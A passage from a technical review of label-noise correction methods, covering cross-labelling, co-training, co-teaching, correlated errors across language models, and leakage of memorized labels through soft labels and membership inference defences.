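The minimum and maximum cover all the examples with the same given label, so the least disputed "dog" label has d = 0 and the most disputed has d = 1. Without the rescaling, a class that is hard to recognize would look full of errors.

The setting γ limits how much weight the method can give the peer's prediction. It is 0.6 for the first 20 passes after the warm-up, which keeps β between 0.2 and 0.8. It then rises to 0.8 for ten passes and to 1 for the rest. Suppose an image is labeled "dog", its peer gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and d is 0.9. At first β is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.74, and the new label gives "cat" a probability of 0.67. Once γ reaches 1, β is 0.9 and "cat" gets 0.81.

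### Removing the split from CrossSplit

Kim and colleagues removed one component at a time. Without the split, both networks train on all the labelled data. Without relabelling, the networks keep their separate halves but train on the given labels. The table gives the highest test accuracy during training, averaged over three runs.

| Data and errors | Full method | Without the split | Without rescaling by class | Without relabelling |
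|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 96.3% | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% symmetric | 91.3% | 90.3% | 75.5% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% asymmetric | 96.9% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 96.0% | 92.2% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 75.7% | 73.6% | 77.7% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% symmetric | 52.4% | 14.2% | 33.4% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% asymmetric | 80.7% | 79.0% | 82.9% | 82.4% |
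| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 76.8% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 69.6% |

The split is the only one of the three components whose removal lowered accuracy in every row. The loss was usually small, with a median of about two points. The exception is CIFAR-100 with 90% symmetric noise, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 14.2%. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so at that noise level about 50 per class have the right label.

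The components evidently depend on each other, so none of them, including the split, has its own share of those 52 points. In the same row, removing the rescaling lowers accuracy by 19 points and removing the relabelling lowers it by 21. Removing a contrastive loss, a further training objective that uses the images without their labels, also lowers it by 21. Together with the 38 points lost by removing the split, these drops add up to about 99 points, far more than the method's whole accuracy.

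On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, accuracy without the split peaked at 92.2% and then fell to an average of 86.2% over the last ten passes, while the full method ended at 95.9%. Comparing the full method with that peak understates the split's value to a developer who has no clean images and so cannot identify the peak. For that developer, the split adds almost ten points instead of four.

In the 90% row for CIFAR-10, probably about 81% of the labels were wrong rather than 90%, because the random draw presumably included the correct class. Kim and colleagues describe symmetric noise as replacing a label with one of the other classes. But with ten classes and 90% of labels replaced, that would make every label equally likely for every image, and no method could learn from them.

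Besides letting a peer see the label, removing the split gives each network twice as many labelled images and twice as many wrong labels to memorize. In the full method, a network cannot memorize the wrong labels in the other half after the warm-up, which protects it even without any relabelling. The ablation therefore measures the value of keeping two networks on separate halves. Isolating the value of out-of-fold relabelling would take a third version, in which each network stays on its half but corrects its own labels.

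The warm-up also weakens the separation in the full method, because each network has already trained on the labels it is about to correct. The independence argument therefore does not strictly hold. Kim and colleagues tracked how often the networks reproduced wrong training labels, and found that this memorization grew during the warm-up, particularly on CIFAR-100. It often fell just after the warm-up and then stayed low, whereas in UNICON, a rival method that does not keep its networks on fixed halves, it rose again within a few passes. The networks seem to forget much of what they memorized, but no run kept them on separate halves from the start to measure how much remained.

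CrossSplit did not always beat its rivals. On CIFAR-10 with 95% symmetric noise, it reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for UNICON. On mini-WebVision, a set of web images with naturally occurring label errors, it led 78.5% to 77.6%, but the ablations cover only artificial errors.

### Relabelling without a split

Haase-Schütz, Stal and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Label Improvement*, found that relabelling without a split gave the best accuracy on MNIST. Their simplest method trains a network on all the noisy labels, replaces every label with the network's in-sample prediction, and starts again with a new network. They compared it with two methods that use a split:

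- **Alternating halves.** A network trained on the first half labels the second. A new network trained on those labels then relabels the first half, and so on.
- **A chain of fragments.** A network trained on the first fragment labels the second, a new network trained on the second labels the third, and so on. No network labels images that an earlier one trained on.

The table gives the percentage by which each method raised its own starting accuracy, with randomly distributed errors and ten rounds of relabelling.

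| Labels changed | No split | Alternating halves | Chain of fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.26% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| 50% | 0.95% | 1.67% | 0.37% |
| 60% | 2.77% | 3.32% | 4.05% |
| 70% | 7.56% | 11.5% | 14.2% |
| 80% | 34.4% | 42.1% | 51.2% |
| 90% | 48.2% | 21.5% | −5.9% |

From 60% to 80% noise, both methods with a split improved more than the one without. But these are relative gains, and the methods did not start level. The first network trains on every given label when there is no split, but on only half of them or fewer when there is one. Suppose the unsplit network starts at 50% accuracy and the split one at 45%. Gains of 34.4% and 42.1% take them to 67.2% and 63.9%, so the method with the larger gain still finishes behind. (The starting figures are invented.)

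Relabelling without a split for 50 rounds gave the best final accuracy, raising the gain at 80% noise to 38.6%. Haase-Schütz and colleagues conclude that the smaller starting set appears to have outweighed the advantage of predicting on unseen data. Their split never uses the given labels outside the first part, whereas cross-labelling trains a model on the labels in each half.

Another comparison on CIFAR-10 used an equal number of labels for both methods. The unsplit method got half of the dataset, and the alternating method got the same amount of labelled data plus the images from the other half, without their labels. The alternating method did better, but it had twice as many images, so the extra data could explain its advantage just as well as the split could.

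The MNIST result makes sense if the network memorized little. Digits are easy to classify, and a small network trained on them can be more accurate than its labels, even on its own training examples. Splitting then removes very little error and halves the labels available for training. On CIFAR-10, however, the larger ResNet32 network overfitted the wrong labels and became less accurate than the labels when it was trained without random cropping and flipping of the images. Unsplit relabelling then failed at most noise levels, but it worked when the images were randomly cropped and flipped.

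CrossSplit's results fit the same explanation. Its networks trained for 300 passes, long enough to memorize the labels, and the split helped most on CIFAR-100 with 90% noise, where each class had the fewest correct labels.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

These image experiments trained networks from scratch, but developers now often start from pretrained models. Such models can still memorize wrong labels. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned image model reproduced almost all of its wrong labels after forty passes over the training data. Yet few recent studies directly test the split.

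Pickler and colleagues made the broadest comparison, although they studied finding wrong labels, not replacing them. They scored each label by the margin between the model's output for the given class and its highest output for any other class. They took this margin either from one point in training or as an average over all training passes, and computed both versions in-sample and out of fold. The table gives the share of wrong labels that each version missed in six of their 17 settings. The models for the first three datasets had memorized many wrong labels. Clothing1M and Food-101N contain naturally occurring errors, while the other datasets have 20% of labels changed at random.

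| Data | One point, in-sample | One point, out of fold | Average, in-sample | Average, out of fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Activity | 31.8% | 25.7% | 7.7% | 14.5% |
| Mushroom | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Cardiotocography | 45.7% | 42.4% | 31.1% | 33.1% |
| Sensorless Drive | 0.6% | 19.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Clothing1M | 30.5% | 30.5% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| Food-101N | 46.2% | 47.2% | 37.7% | 39.2% |

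With scores from one point in training, splitting improved detection on all three datasets where the models had memorized labels, but in only one of the other 14 settings. With scores averaged over training, splitting made detection worse in 16 of the 17 settings, including those three. The average already includes predictions from before the model memorized anything, so splitting removes little further memorization but still reduces the training data.

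*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) also reports an advantage from reusing the same data, this time in linear regression. A teacher with a penalty on large coefficients makes predictions, and a student of the same kind learns from them. Across penalty strengths, students that reused the teacher's training inputs tended to do better than students that learned from predictions on an equal number of fresh inputs. The fresh inputs had no labels of their own, so the experiment does not test label repair, but in this experiment keeping the teacher away from the inputs it labels brought no benefit.

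Recent distillation studies, including those of Tran and colleagues and Tanna and colleagues, use out-of-fold labels without comparing them to labels produced without a split. Tanna and colleagues report that out-of-fold labels can be worse than the originals. On five small datasets, reducing the weight of the soft labels to zero raised a neural network student's AUC from 0.829 to 0.863. The original labels in those datasets were mostly clean, so there were few errors to correct.

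For language models that relabel written answers, the comparison is still missing.

### Data, compute and the number of folds

With K folds, each model trains on (K − 1)/K of the data, and a developer has to train K models. The total amount of training is therefore

K × (K − 1)/K = K − 1

times that of one model trained on everything, if the number of passes stays the same. Two half-data models together cost no more to train than one full model. The price of cross-labelling is mainly in data, and the price of using many folds is mainly in compute.

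The table assumes a simple learning curve in which the part of a model's error that more data can remove shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A model trained on all the data has 10 percentage points of this error.

| Folds | Data per model | Training compared with one full model | Removable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 times | 14.1 points |
| 3 | 67% | 2 times | 12.2 points |
| 5 | 80% | 4 times | 11.2 points |
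| 10 | 90% | 9 times | 10.5 points |
| 20 | 95% | 19 times | 10.3 points |

Five folds give most of the benefit. Going from two folds to five removes about 3 points, while going from five to ten removes less than one more and takes over twice as much training. Training the final model adds one more full run in every row.

Experiments with five and ten folds support this. Tanna and colleagues found no distinguishable difference between three, five and ten. *Modeling Doppler Shifts in Radial-Velocity Data with Deep Learning* (2026), which looks for faint signals of planets in about 2,000 spectra of starlight, found minimal differences between five folds and ten. For all but the weakest signals, ten folds did slightly better in about 5% of cases, which did not justify training twice as many networks. Neither study tried to correct wrong labels, and neither tested two folds, where each model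 loses the most training data.

More folds help most when the learning curve is steep, as it typically is for small datasets and models trained from scratch. More folds can also matter when the model is only about as accurate as the labels. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong. Replacing every label with a model's prediction makes the dataset worse if models trained on half of the data are wrong on 32% of new examples, but improves it if training on 90% of the data lowers that error rate to 28%.

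Rare kinds of example are another reason to use more folds. Suppose a dataset contains only two photographs of hairless cats. If examples are randomly assigned to K folds, both photographs land in the same fold with probability 1/K, which is 50% with two folds and 10% with ten. When that happens, the model that relabels them was trained without any hairless cats. For three such photographs, the probability that all share a fold is 1/K², or 25% with two folds and 1% with ten. Stratified folds, which contain equal proportions of each class, prevent this for whole classes, but not for hairless cats if the only label is "cat".

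A developer can also use the extra compute to repeat the split. Five repetitions of cross-labelling take as much compute as training five full models and give five out-of-fold predictions for each example, while ten folds take as much as nine full models and give one. Averaging the five predictions makes the result depend less on how the data was divided, but each prediction still comes from a model trained on half of the data. Repetition is the better use of compute when the learning curve is flat and the predictions vary a lot between splits.

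Some researchers both split the data and take a vote among several models. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024), a study of mislabelled images of small crustaceans, used ten folds and trained 14 different models for each. If most of the 14 disagreed with an image's label, the method marked the label as wrong. This took 140 training runs, each on 90% of the data, which is as much training as 126 runs on the full dataset.

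## Do the two learners need different features as well as different examples?

Cross-labelling trains its two models on different examples but the same features, so both can learn the same systematic errors. In co-training, an older method, each of the two learners uses a different set of features and labels examples for the other.

### Two views of a web page

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, introduced co-training and tested it on finding the home pages of university courses. They had 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments, and 22% of these were course home pages. Each page had two kinds of evidence, or views: the words on the page and the words in the links to it. The learners started with correct labels for only 12 pages.

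1. Train one naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each word as separate evidence, on the page words of the labelled pages. Train another on their link words.
2. Draw a pool of 75 unlabelled pages. Each classifier labels the one page that it most confidently considers a course page and the three that it most confidently considers something else.
3. Add these pages to the labelled set, refill the pool and retrain both classifiers. Repeat this 30 times.

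The page classifier misclassified 6.2% of new pages, compared with 12.9% when trained on the 12 labels alone. The link classifier's error rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. Multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities gave an error rate of 5.0%, down from 11.1%. These figures are averages over five random divisions of one dataset, where always answering "not a course page" is wrong 22% of the time.

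Co-training addresses a shortage of labels rather than errors in them. But the labels the two learners add are often wrong, so each could learn the other's mistakes.

### Why one learner's mistakes look random to the other

Blum and Mitchell's theory makes two assumptions. First, each view is sufficient, meaning that some rule using only the page words classifies every page correctly, and so does some rule using only the link words. Second, the views are conditionally independent given the class, meaning that the link words carry no information about the page words among course pages, and the same is true among all other pages.

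Suppose 220 of 1,000 pages are course pages. The link classifier labels 150 of the 1,000 pages "course", and 110 of those labels are right. It misses half of the course pages and wrongly includes 40 of the other 780 pages, or 5.1%.

Which course pages it misses depends only on their link words. Since these are independent of the page words, the 110 missed course pages contain the same words, in the same proportions, as the 110 that it found. If "homework" appears on 70% of course pages and 10% of other pages, the page learner encounters it at these rates:

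- On pages labelled "course": (110 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.1)/150 = 54%.
- On pages labelled "other": (110 × 0.7 + 740 × 0.1)/850 = 18%.

The gap has shrunk from 60 points to 36, but it still has the correct sign, and the gap for every other word shrinks by the same factor. Within each class, no page word predicts where the link classifier went wrong, so its errors act like random flips when the page learner trains on its labels.

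In general, let p be the share of course pages, c the share of pages that the first classifier labels "course", and q the share of those labels that are right. The error rates on course pages (α) and other pages (β) are

α = 1 − qc/p and β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p), so α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)).

The sum is below 1 whenever q exceeds p, which only requires the classifier to choose course pages better than chance. Even very unequal error rates can then be made equal and kept below 50%. In the example, randomly flipping 31% of the "other" labels to "course" makes both error rates 34.5%. With enough pages, a learner can still find the right rule from labels that are wrong at random less than half of the time. Blum and Mitchell prove that the second learner needs only a weak first classifier and unlabelled pages, as long as it can learn from randomly flipped labels.

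This covers some systematic errors that the guarantee for sample splitting does not. For example, a supervisor might recognize wolves in photographs mainly by the snow around them, and so call 70% of wolves "dog" and 5% of dogs "wolf". A model trained on either half of the photographs can learn to rely on snow too, but a model trained on recordings of the same animals' calls cannot, if the calls are the same with and without snow. The supervisor's two error rates add up to 75%, so the second model can recover the right rule. If the supervisor calls every animal "dog", the rates add up to 100% and a second view does not help.

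Conditional independence is rare. If the link classifier misses seminars because their links contain the word "seminar", the pages probably contain it too, so the page learner can learn that seminars are not courses. Blum and Mitchell suggest that their theorem casts doubt on the independence assumption.

### Agreement, expansion and difference

Under conditional independence, agreement between the learners is strong evidence that they are right. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved that the rate at which two learners disagree on unlabelled data limits how often they can be wrong. A case with two classes shows why. Let the learners be wrong with probabilities a and b, both below one half, on each class. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

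disagreement = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b(1 − 2a).

The rate at which the learners disagree is never less than either learner's error rate, a or b. If they disagree on 5% of pages, neither is wrong on more than 5%. The learners would also agree if both had swapped the two classes, so the developer needs correct labels only to rule that out.

Two models trained on random halves of the data offer no such assurance, because they can agree on the same systematic error.

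Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. At any stage, each learner is confident about some of the course pages. Their condition, called expansion, requires that for some fixed k above zero,

Pr(exactly one is confident) ≥ k × min[Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is confident)].

With k = 0.5, if both learners are confident about 20% of the course pages, there must be at least a further 10% on which one can teach the other. Labels then spread over many rounds, whereas one round can be enough under independence. In exchange for not requiring independence, the proof assumes that the learners are never confident and wrong. In simulations where the two views of some examples suggested opposite classes, wrong labels spread too, and accuracy rose before it fell.

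Wang and Zhou (2007), in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms*, showed that learners can help each other even with identical features, provided that they differ enough in other ways. Suppose the first learner labels u new examples for the second, which already has l correctly labelled ones. Under some technical conditions, the limit on the second learner's error changes from b₀ to

b₁ = b₀ + (u/l)(a₀ − d),

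or to zero if this is negative. Here a₀ is the limit on the first learner's error, and d is how often the retrained second learner disagrees with the first. The limit improves only if d is greater than a₀, so a learner that mostly reproduces its teacher's answers has no guarantee of getting better.

They tested this on the words of Blum and Mitchell's web pages, without the links. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, started with 12 labelled pages and an error rate of 13.7%. Its error fell to 12.3% when its partner was a neural network that had initially disagreed with it on 1.8% of pages, and to 9.7% when its partner was a naive Bayes classifier that had disagreed on 6.9%. The two partners started with similar error rates (13.9% and 13.3%), so their accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference. Naive Bayes also helped more in two runs with more labelled pages, but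 in those runs it had started out clearly more accurate.

### What two random halves have in common

Two copies of one model differ much less than a support vector machine and naive Bayes do. Write the first copy's error on a new input x as s(x) + v_A(x), and the second copy's as s(x) + v_B(x). The shared part, s(x), is the average error over all the training sets of that size that the developer might have collected. The other part is the deviation due to the particular half. If the examples are independent, so are v_A and v_B, but s is the same for both copies. If the errors average zero over all inputs, their correlation is

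Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(v)).

If s accounts for 80% of the variance, the correlation is 0.8. More training data typically reduces v but does not remove s, so the mistakes of well-trained copies can be more alike than those of poorly trained ones.

The shared part comes from the supervisor's systematic errors and the model's own bias, which results from its features, architecture and pretraining. Using different features can reduce both, while changing only the model mainly affects its bias.

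### Co-teaching

Co-teaching relies on an even smaller difference, since its two networks share an architecture and the whole dataset and differ only in their random starting weights. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained the networks side by side on small batches of examples:

1. Each network calculates its loss on every example in the batch and selects the examples with the lowest loss.
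2. Each network trains on the examples that the other selected.

Networks usually fit right labels before wrong ones, so a low loss early in training suggests that a label is right. The networks select nearly every example at first, but over ten passes through the data the selected share falls to the share of correct labels, which Han and colleagues assumed they knew. With 45% of labels wrong, each network ends up selecting 55% of each batch.

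If a single network selects its own examples, training on a wrong label lowers its loss on that example, which makes it more likely to select the example again. Having two networks exchange their selections interrupts this loop. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten passes.

| Errors | Ordinary training | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
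| 20% symmetric | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50% symmetric | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45% to one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

With symmetric errors, most of the gain comes from the selection, and the second network adds less than three points. When all the mislabeled examples from a class get the same wrong label, the second network adds more than 14 points, but only about three on CIFAR-100.

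Co-teaching does not use out-of-fold predictions. Each network may have already trained on the labels it judges, so the method works only if the networks discard wrong labels before memorizing them.

The two networks also become more similar during training. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that the distance between the networks' outputs on MNIST shrank steadily during co-teaching. Their different starting weights matter less as both train on the same data and on each other's selections. Once they select the same examples, exchanging selections is equivalent to each network selecting for itself. Wang and Zhou's analysis of co-training similarly predicts that a learner that gets most of its labels from its partner becomes a copy of it.

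Yu and colleagues kept the two networks different by first discarding every example on which their predictions agreed, then exchanging low-loss examples from the rest. This gave higher accuracy than ordinary co-teaching. Training on disagreements without selecting for low loss did not work, because many of the disputed examples have wrong labels. A fixed split, as in CrossSplit, also maintains a difference between the networks, but only in which labels they train on.

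### Do different language models make different mistakes?

To make the two learners differ more, a developer could train a model from one family on the first half of the data and a model from another family on the second half. This helps only if the families make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

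In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer.

Three other studies compare similar models with less similar ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) examines answers to questions about images. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. When comparing families, they read each model's verdict from its internal activations with a simple classifier called a probe.

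| Study | Error correlation, same model or family | Error correlation, different model or family |
|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 (same model) | 0.59 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The studies measure errors differently, so the rows cannot be compared with one another. Within each row, choosing a different model or family lowers the correlation, but most of it remains. The first row is the closest to two copies of one model, but it compares repeated answers from identical weights, and copies trained on separate halves of the data would probably be somewhat less alike.

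Correlation also limits what a larger group of models can add. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models used as judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The dependence was stronger among highly accurate frontier models, including those from different companies.

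For written answers, pairwise correlations can underestimate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that on open-ended mathematics and programming problems, they all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations predicted. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model almost always had the right answer.

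### Choosing a partner for the other half

A lower correlation does not always mean fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues use an exact formula for this. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the partner from the other family accepts 30%, shared errors rise to 10.8%. In the experiments, pairs from different families shared fewer errors than pairs from the same family with one type of probe (8.9% against 9.8%) and more with the other (8.9% against 8.4%). Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they belonged to the same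 family.

The benefit of mixing model families may be even smaller for label repair. These studies measure mistakes that models make without a common supervisor. In cross-labelling, models from two families would probably learn the supervisor's systematic errors as readily as two copies of one model would. Mixing families is more likely to help with errors that only one family tends to make or imitate. In iterative label refinement, it might also give the judge more proposals that differ from the current answers.

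The nearest evidence from training is in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Goel, Strüber and colleagues trained stronger students on weaker supervisors' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Students improved more when their mistakes before training overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between overlap and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. This supports pairing models that know different things, although the experiment varied the similarity between supervisor and student, not between two students trained on separate halves of the data. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers, so models that complement each other may become harder to find.

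Before comparing pairs of learners, it is worth looking for information that the supervisor did not use. If the supervisor sorted customer requests by their wording alone, for example, a second learner could sort them by which help pages each customer had visited. With a small set of correct labels, a developer can then measure the accuracy and shared errors of several candidate pairs instead of relying on the names of their model families.

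## Can removed errors return through soft labels or repeated rounds?

Cross-labelling keeps an example's old label out of the training data for the model that relabels it, but the old label still influences the rest of the refined training set. Suppose an annotator mislabelled a photograph of a cat in half A as "dog". The model trained on A memorizes that label and then labels half B. If its predictions for B contain traces of the memorized "dog", a model trained on them may learn to call the cat a dog again. Soft labels could carry such traces in their small probabilities, and repeated relabelling can allow the error to return even with hard labels.

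### Recovering labels that a student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether soft labels can carry memorized labels from a teacher to a student. They used random labels, which no model can predict from the inputs, so a student that does better than guessing must be drawing on the teacher. The simplest experiment worked as follows:

1. Scatter points on a plane and give each one a random class out of three.
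2. Train a small network, the teacher, until it fits every label.
3. Have the teacher write soft labels for 60% of the points, and train a student of the same design on them.
4. Test the student on the other 40%, whose labels the teacher memorized and the student never saw.

The student got about 50% of these labels right. A network trained on the plain classes of the same 60% got about 30%, no better than guessing. With 20 classes and larger networks, the student got about 66% right and the other network about 6%.

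Removed errors can return through soft labels because a network uses the same weights for many inputs. When training adjusts those weights to fit one point, the network's probabilities for other points shift slightly, and a student that sees enough of these shifts can partly reconstruct the teacher.

How visible the shifts are depends on a setting called the temperature, τ. A network computes a score zₖ for each class k and converts the scores to probabilities:

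probability of class k = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

Suppose the scores for "cat", "dog" and "wolf" are 10, 4 and 0. At τ = 1, "cat" gets 99.7% and the other two share the remaining 0.3%. At τ = 10, the probabilities are 52%, 29% and 19%, so a student can easily learn how the teacher ranks the unlikely classes. At τ = 0.1, the soft label is practically a hard one.

Behrens and Zdeborová varied the temperature in experiments with small transformers, the type of network used in language models. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Each teacher trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Networks on this task memorize their training sums long before they learn the rule, so a teacher stopped early has mostly memorized those sums.

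At τ = 10, students of such a teacher did better on sums that the teacher had memorized than on sums that were new to both models. With enough soft labels, they correctly answered every memorized sum that had been held out of their own training. On new sums, they only matched the teacher's poor accuracy, although they had trained five times as long. At τ = 0.1, the choice of teacher made no difference, and students with enough data discovered the rule. High-temperature labels passed on the teacher's memorized answers and kept the students from improving on the teacher.

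For linear models, it is possible to calculate when a student recovers everything. Suppose each input has d features, and the teacher's score is a weighted sum of them whose sign decides between two classes. With many features, the teacher can fit random labels on up to about 2d examples. Each score that the student sees is one linear equation in the teacher's d unknown weights, so d independent equations are enough to find them. If the teacher trained on n examples and the student sees its scores on a share ρ of them, the student can recover every memorized label when

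1/ρ ≤ n/d ≤ 2.

With 1,000 features, 1,500 examples and ρ = 0.8, the student has 1,200 equations for 1,000 unknowns. It solves for the teacher's weights and uses them to recover the 300 labels it never saw. In an experiment with 1,600 features and the same ρ, students got at least 99% of the hidden labels right once the ratio of examples to features, n/d, reached about 1.26, close to the predicted 1.25.

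A student network with a hidden layer can learn from a teacher's soft labels in two ways. It may memorize the soft labels, which reveals some of the hidden labels, or it may reproduce the teacher's whole function, which reveals all of them. In some runs, the student memorized for a while before its accuracy on the hidden labels jumped to 100%.

Behrens and Zdeborová also tried GPT-2, an early language model, on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned to one of 1,000 classes at random. Students that saw soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences got 21%, 52% and 65% of the others right. Random guessing would have gotten 0.1% right. No student recovered the GPT-2 teacher completely.

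### When the teacher labels only new inputs

These students learned from the teacher's outputs on the same inputs the teacher was trained on, where memorized labels affect the outputs most directly. In cross-labelling, the model trained on A labels only B.

For linear models the difference does not matter, because a model's weights can be recovered from its scores on as many independent inputs as there are features. Suppose each half has 1,500 examples with 1,000 features. The model trained on A can memorize 1,500 random labels, and its scores on B then determine its weights exactly. A second linear model trained only on those scores will reproduce every wrong label in A.

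The final model in cross-labelling is better protected because it also trains on A, where the other half's model has given the mislabelled cat a new label. If that label is "cat", it will usually outweigh faint traces of the error in other photographs. The hidden examples in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments had no such label. The danger is greater in a second round, when a model that trained only on B relabels A.

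Research on privacy provides evidence about neural networks that label new inputs. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's predictions to guess whether a given example was in its training data. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used this attack on student models to find out what their teachers had trained on. They removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, then set aside 30,000 images for training teachers and a separate 14,725 for the teachers to label and the students to learn from.

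Attacks on the students identified many of the teachers' training images almost as reliably as attacks on the teachers did, even though no student was trained on those images. Distillation made the attacks less successful on average, but for 5% of the images, attack accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. In one case, an attacker could use predictions for ten other images to tell with 73% accuracy whether a teacher had been trained on a photograph of a red parrot. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others contained similar reds, and training on the parrot had made the teacher's predictions for them slightly more bird-like.

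The attacker compares the student with many models trained with and without the image, and can detect a shift in probability far too small to change the student's answer. An attack can therefore succeed even if the student would not repeat a wrong label. The results show that traces pass through new inputs, but not how often these traces would undo a correction.

Developers can weaken the traces by passing on less of each prediction. In one of Behrens and Zdeborová's tests, setting only the smallest of 100 probabilities in each soft label to zero sharply reduced the student's accuracy on hidden labels. Removing one class's probabilities from the soft labels of examples from all other classes also made the student much worse at recovering that class. Removing every training example of the class did much less damage, so most of the information was in the soft labels of examples from other classes.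 Hard labels discard these small probabilities. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, though it was modest in Jagielski and colleagues' tests. Going from τ = 4 to τ = 0.1 cut the share of images that attackers could identify at a fixed false-alarm rate about fourfold, and hardly changed the students' accuracy.

### Out-of-fold soft labels as a privacy defence

Cross-fitting can itself serve as a defence against these attacks. Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, present a method called SELENA:

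1. Train 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, so that each example is missing from the training data of exactly ten models.
2. For each example, average the soft predictions of those ten models.
3. Train a final model on all the inputs, with these averages as labels.

Each of the 25 models trains on about 60% of the data. Tang and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees only the averaged prediction for an example can do no better than guess whether the example was in the dataset. As in label repair, this is because the prediction has the same distribution whether or not the example was included.

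They also tested having all 25 models, including the 15 trained on the example, contribute to every prediction. The table gives the accuracy of the best direct attack. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Purchase100 contains shopping records, and Texas100 contains hospital records.

| Data | Average of all 25 models | Average of the ten that never saw the example | SELENA's final model |
|---|---|---|---|
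| Purchase100 | 62.0% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Texas100 | 67.7% | 50.7% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.2% | 50.8% | 55.1% |

Leaving out the models that had seen the example removed almost all evidence that it was in the training data and lowered test accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Both conditions used the same trained models, unlike in most ablations of a split.

Attacks became somewhat more accurate again after the final model trained on the out-of-fold labels. The old labels may have returned, but the final model also trains on every input and can memorize the new labels, which an attacker might detect instead.

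The proof covers only a single query about the example itself, not traces in the labels of other examples. Tang and colleagues note that two nearly identical inputs with different labels could reveal each other, but they expected such pairs to be rare in real data. In CIFAR-100, only 6 of 50,000 training images had a differently labelled test image within the smallest distance they examined.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested this weakness with deliberately mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Against SELENA, an attacker identified 13.8% of these images as training data, about twice the rate for correctly labelled images, while wrongly flagging at most one in a thousand of the images left out of training.

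When half of the training sets also contained a correctly labelled copy of the image, the figure rose to 52.7%. The copy gets its soft label from models that never trained on it, but some of them trained on the mislabelled original, so the wrong label affects the soft label that the final model learns from. In a more extreme test, every training set contained a copy with the same wrong label, and the attacker identified 99.7% of the originals. That test is artificial, because Aerni and colleagues found no natural pair of near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 in which both images were mislabelled.

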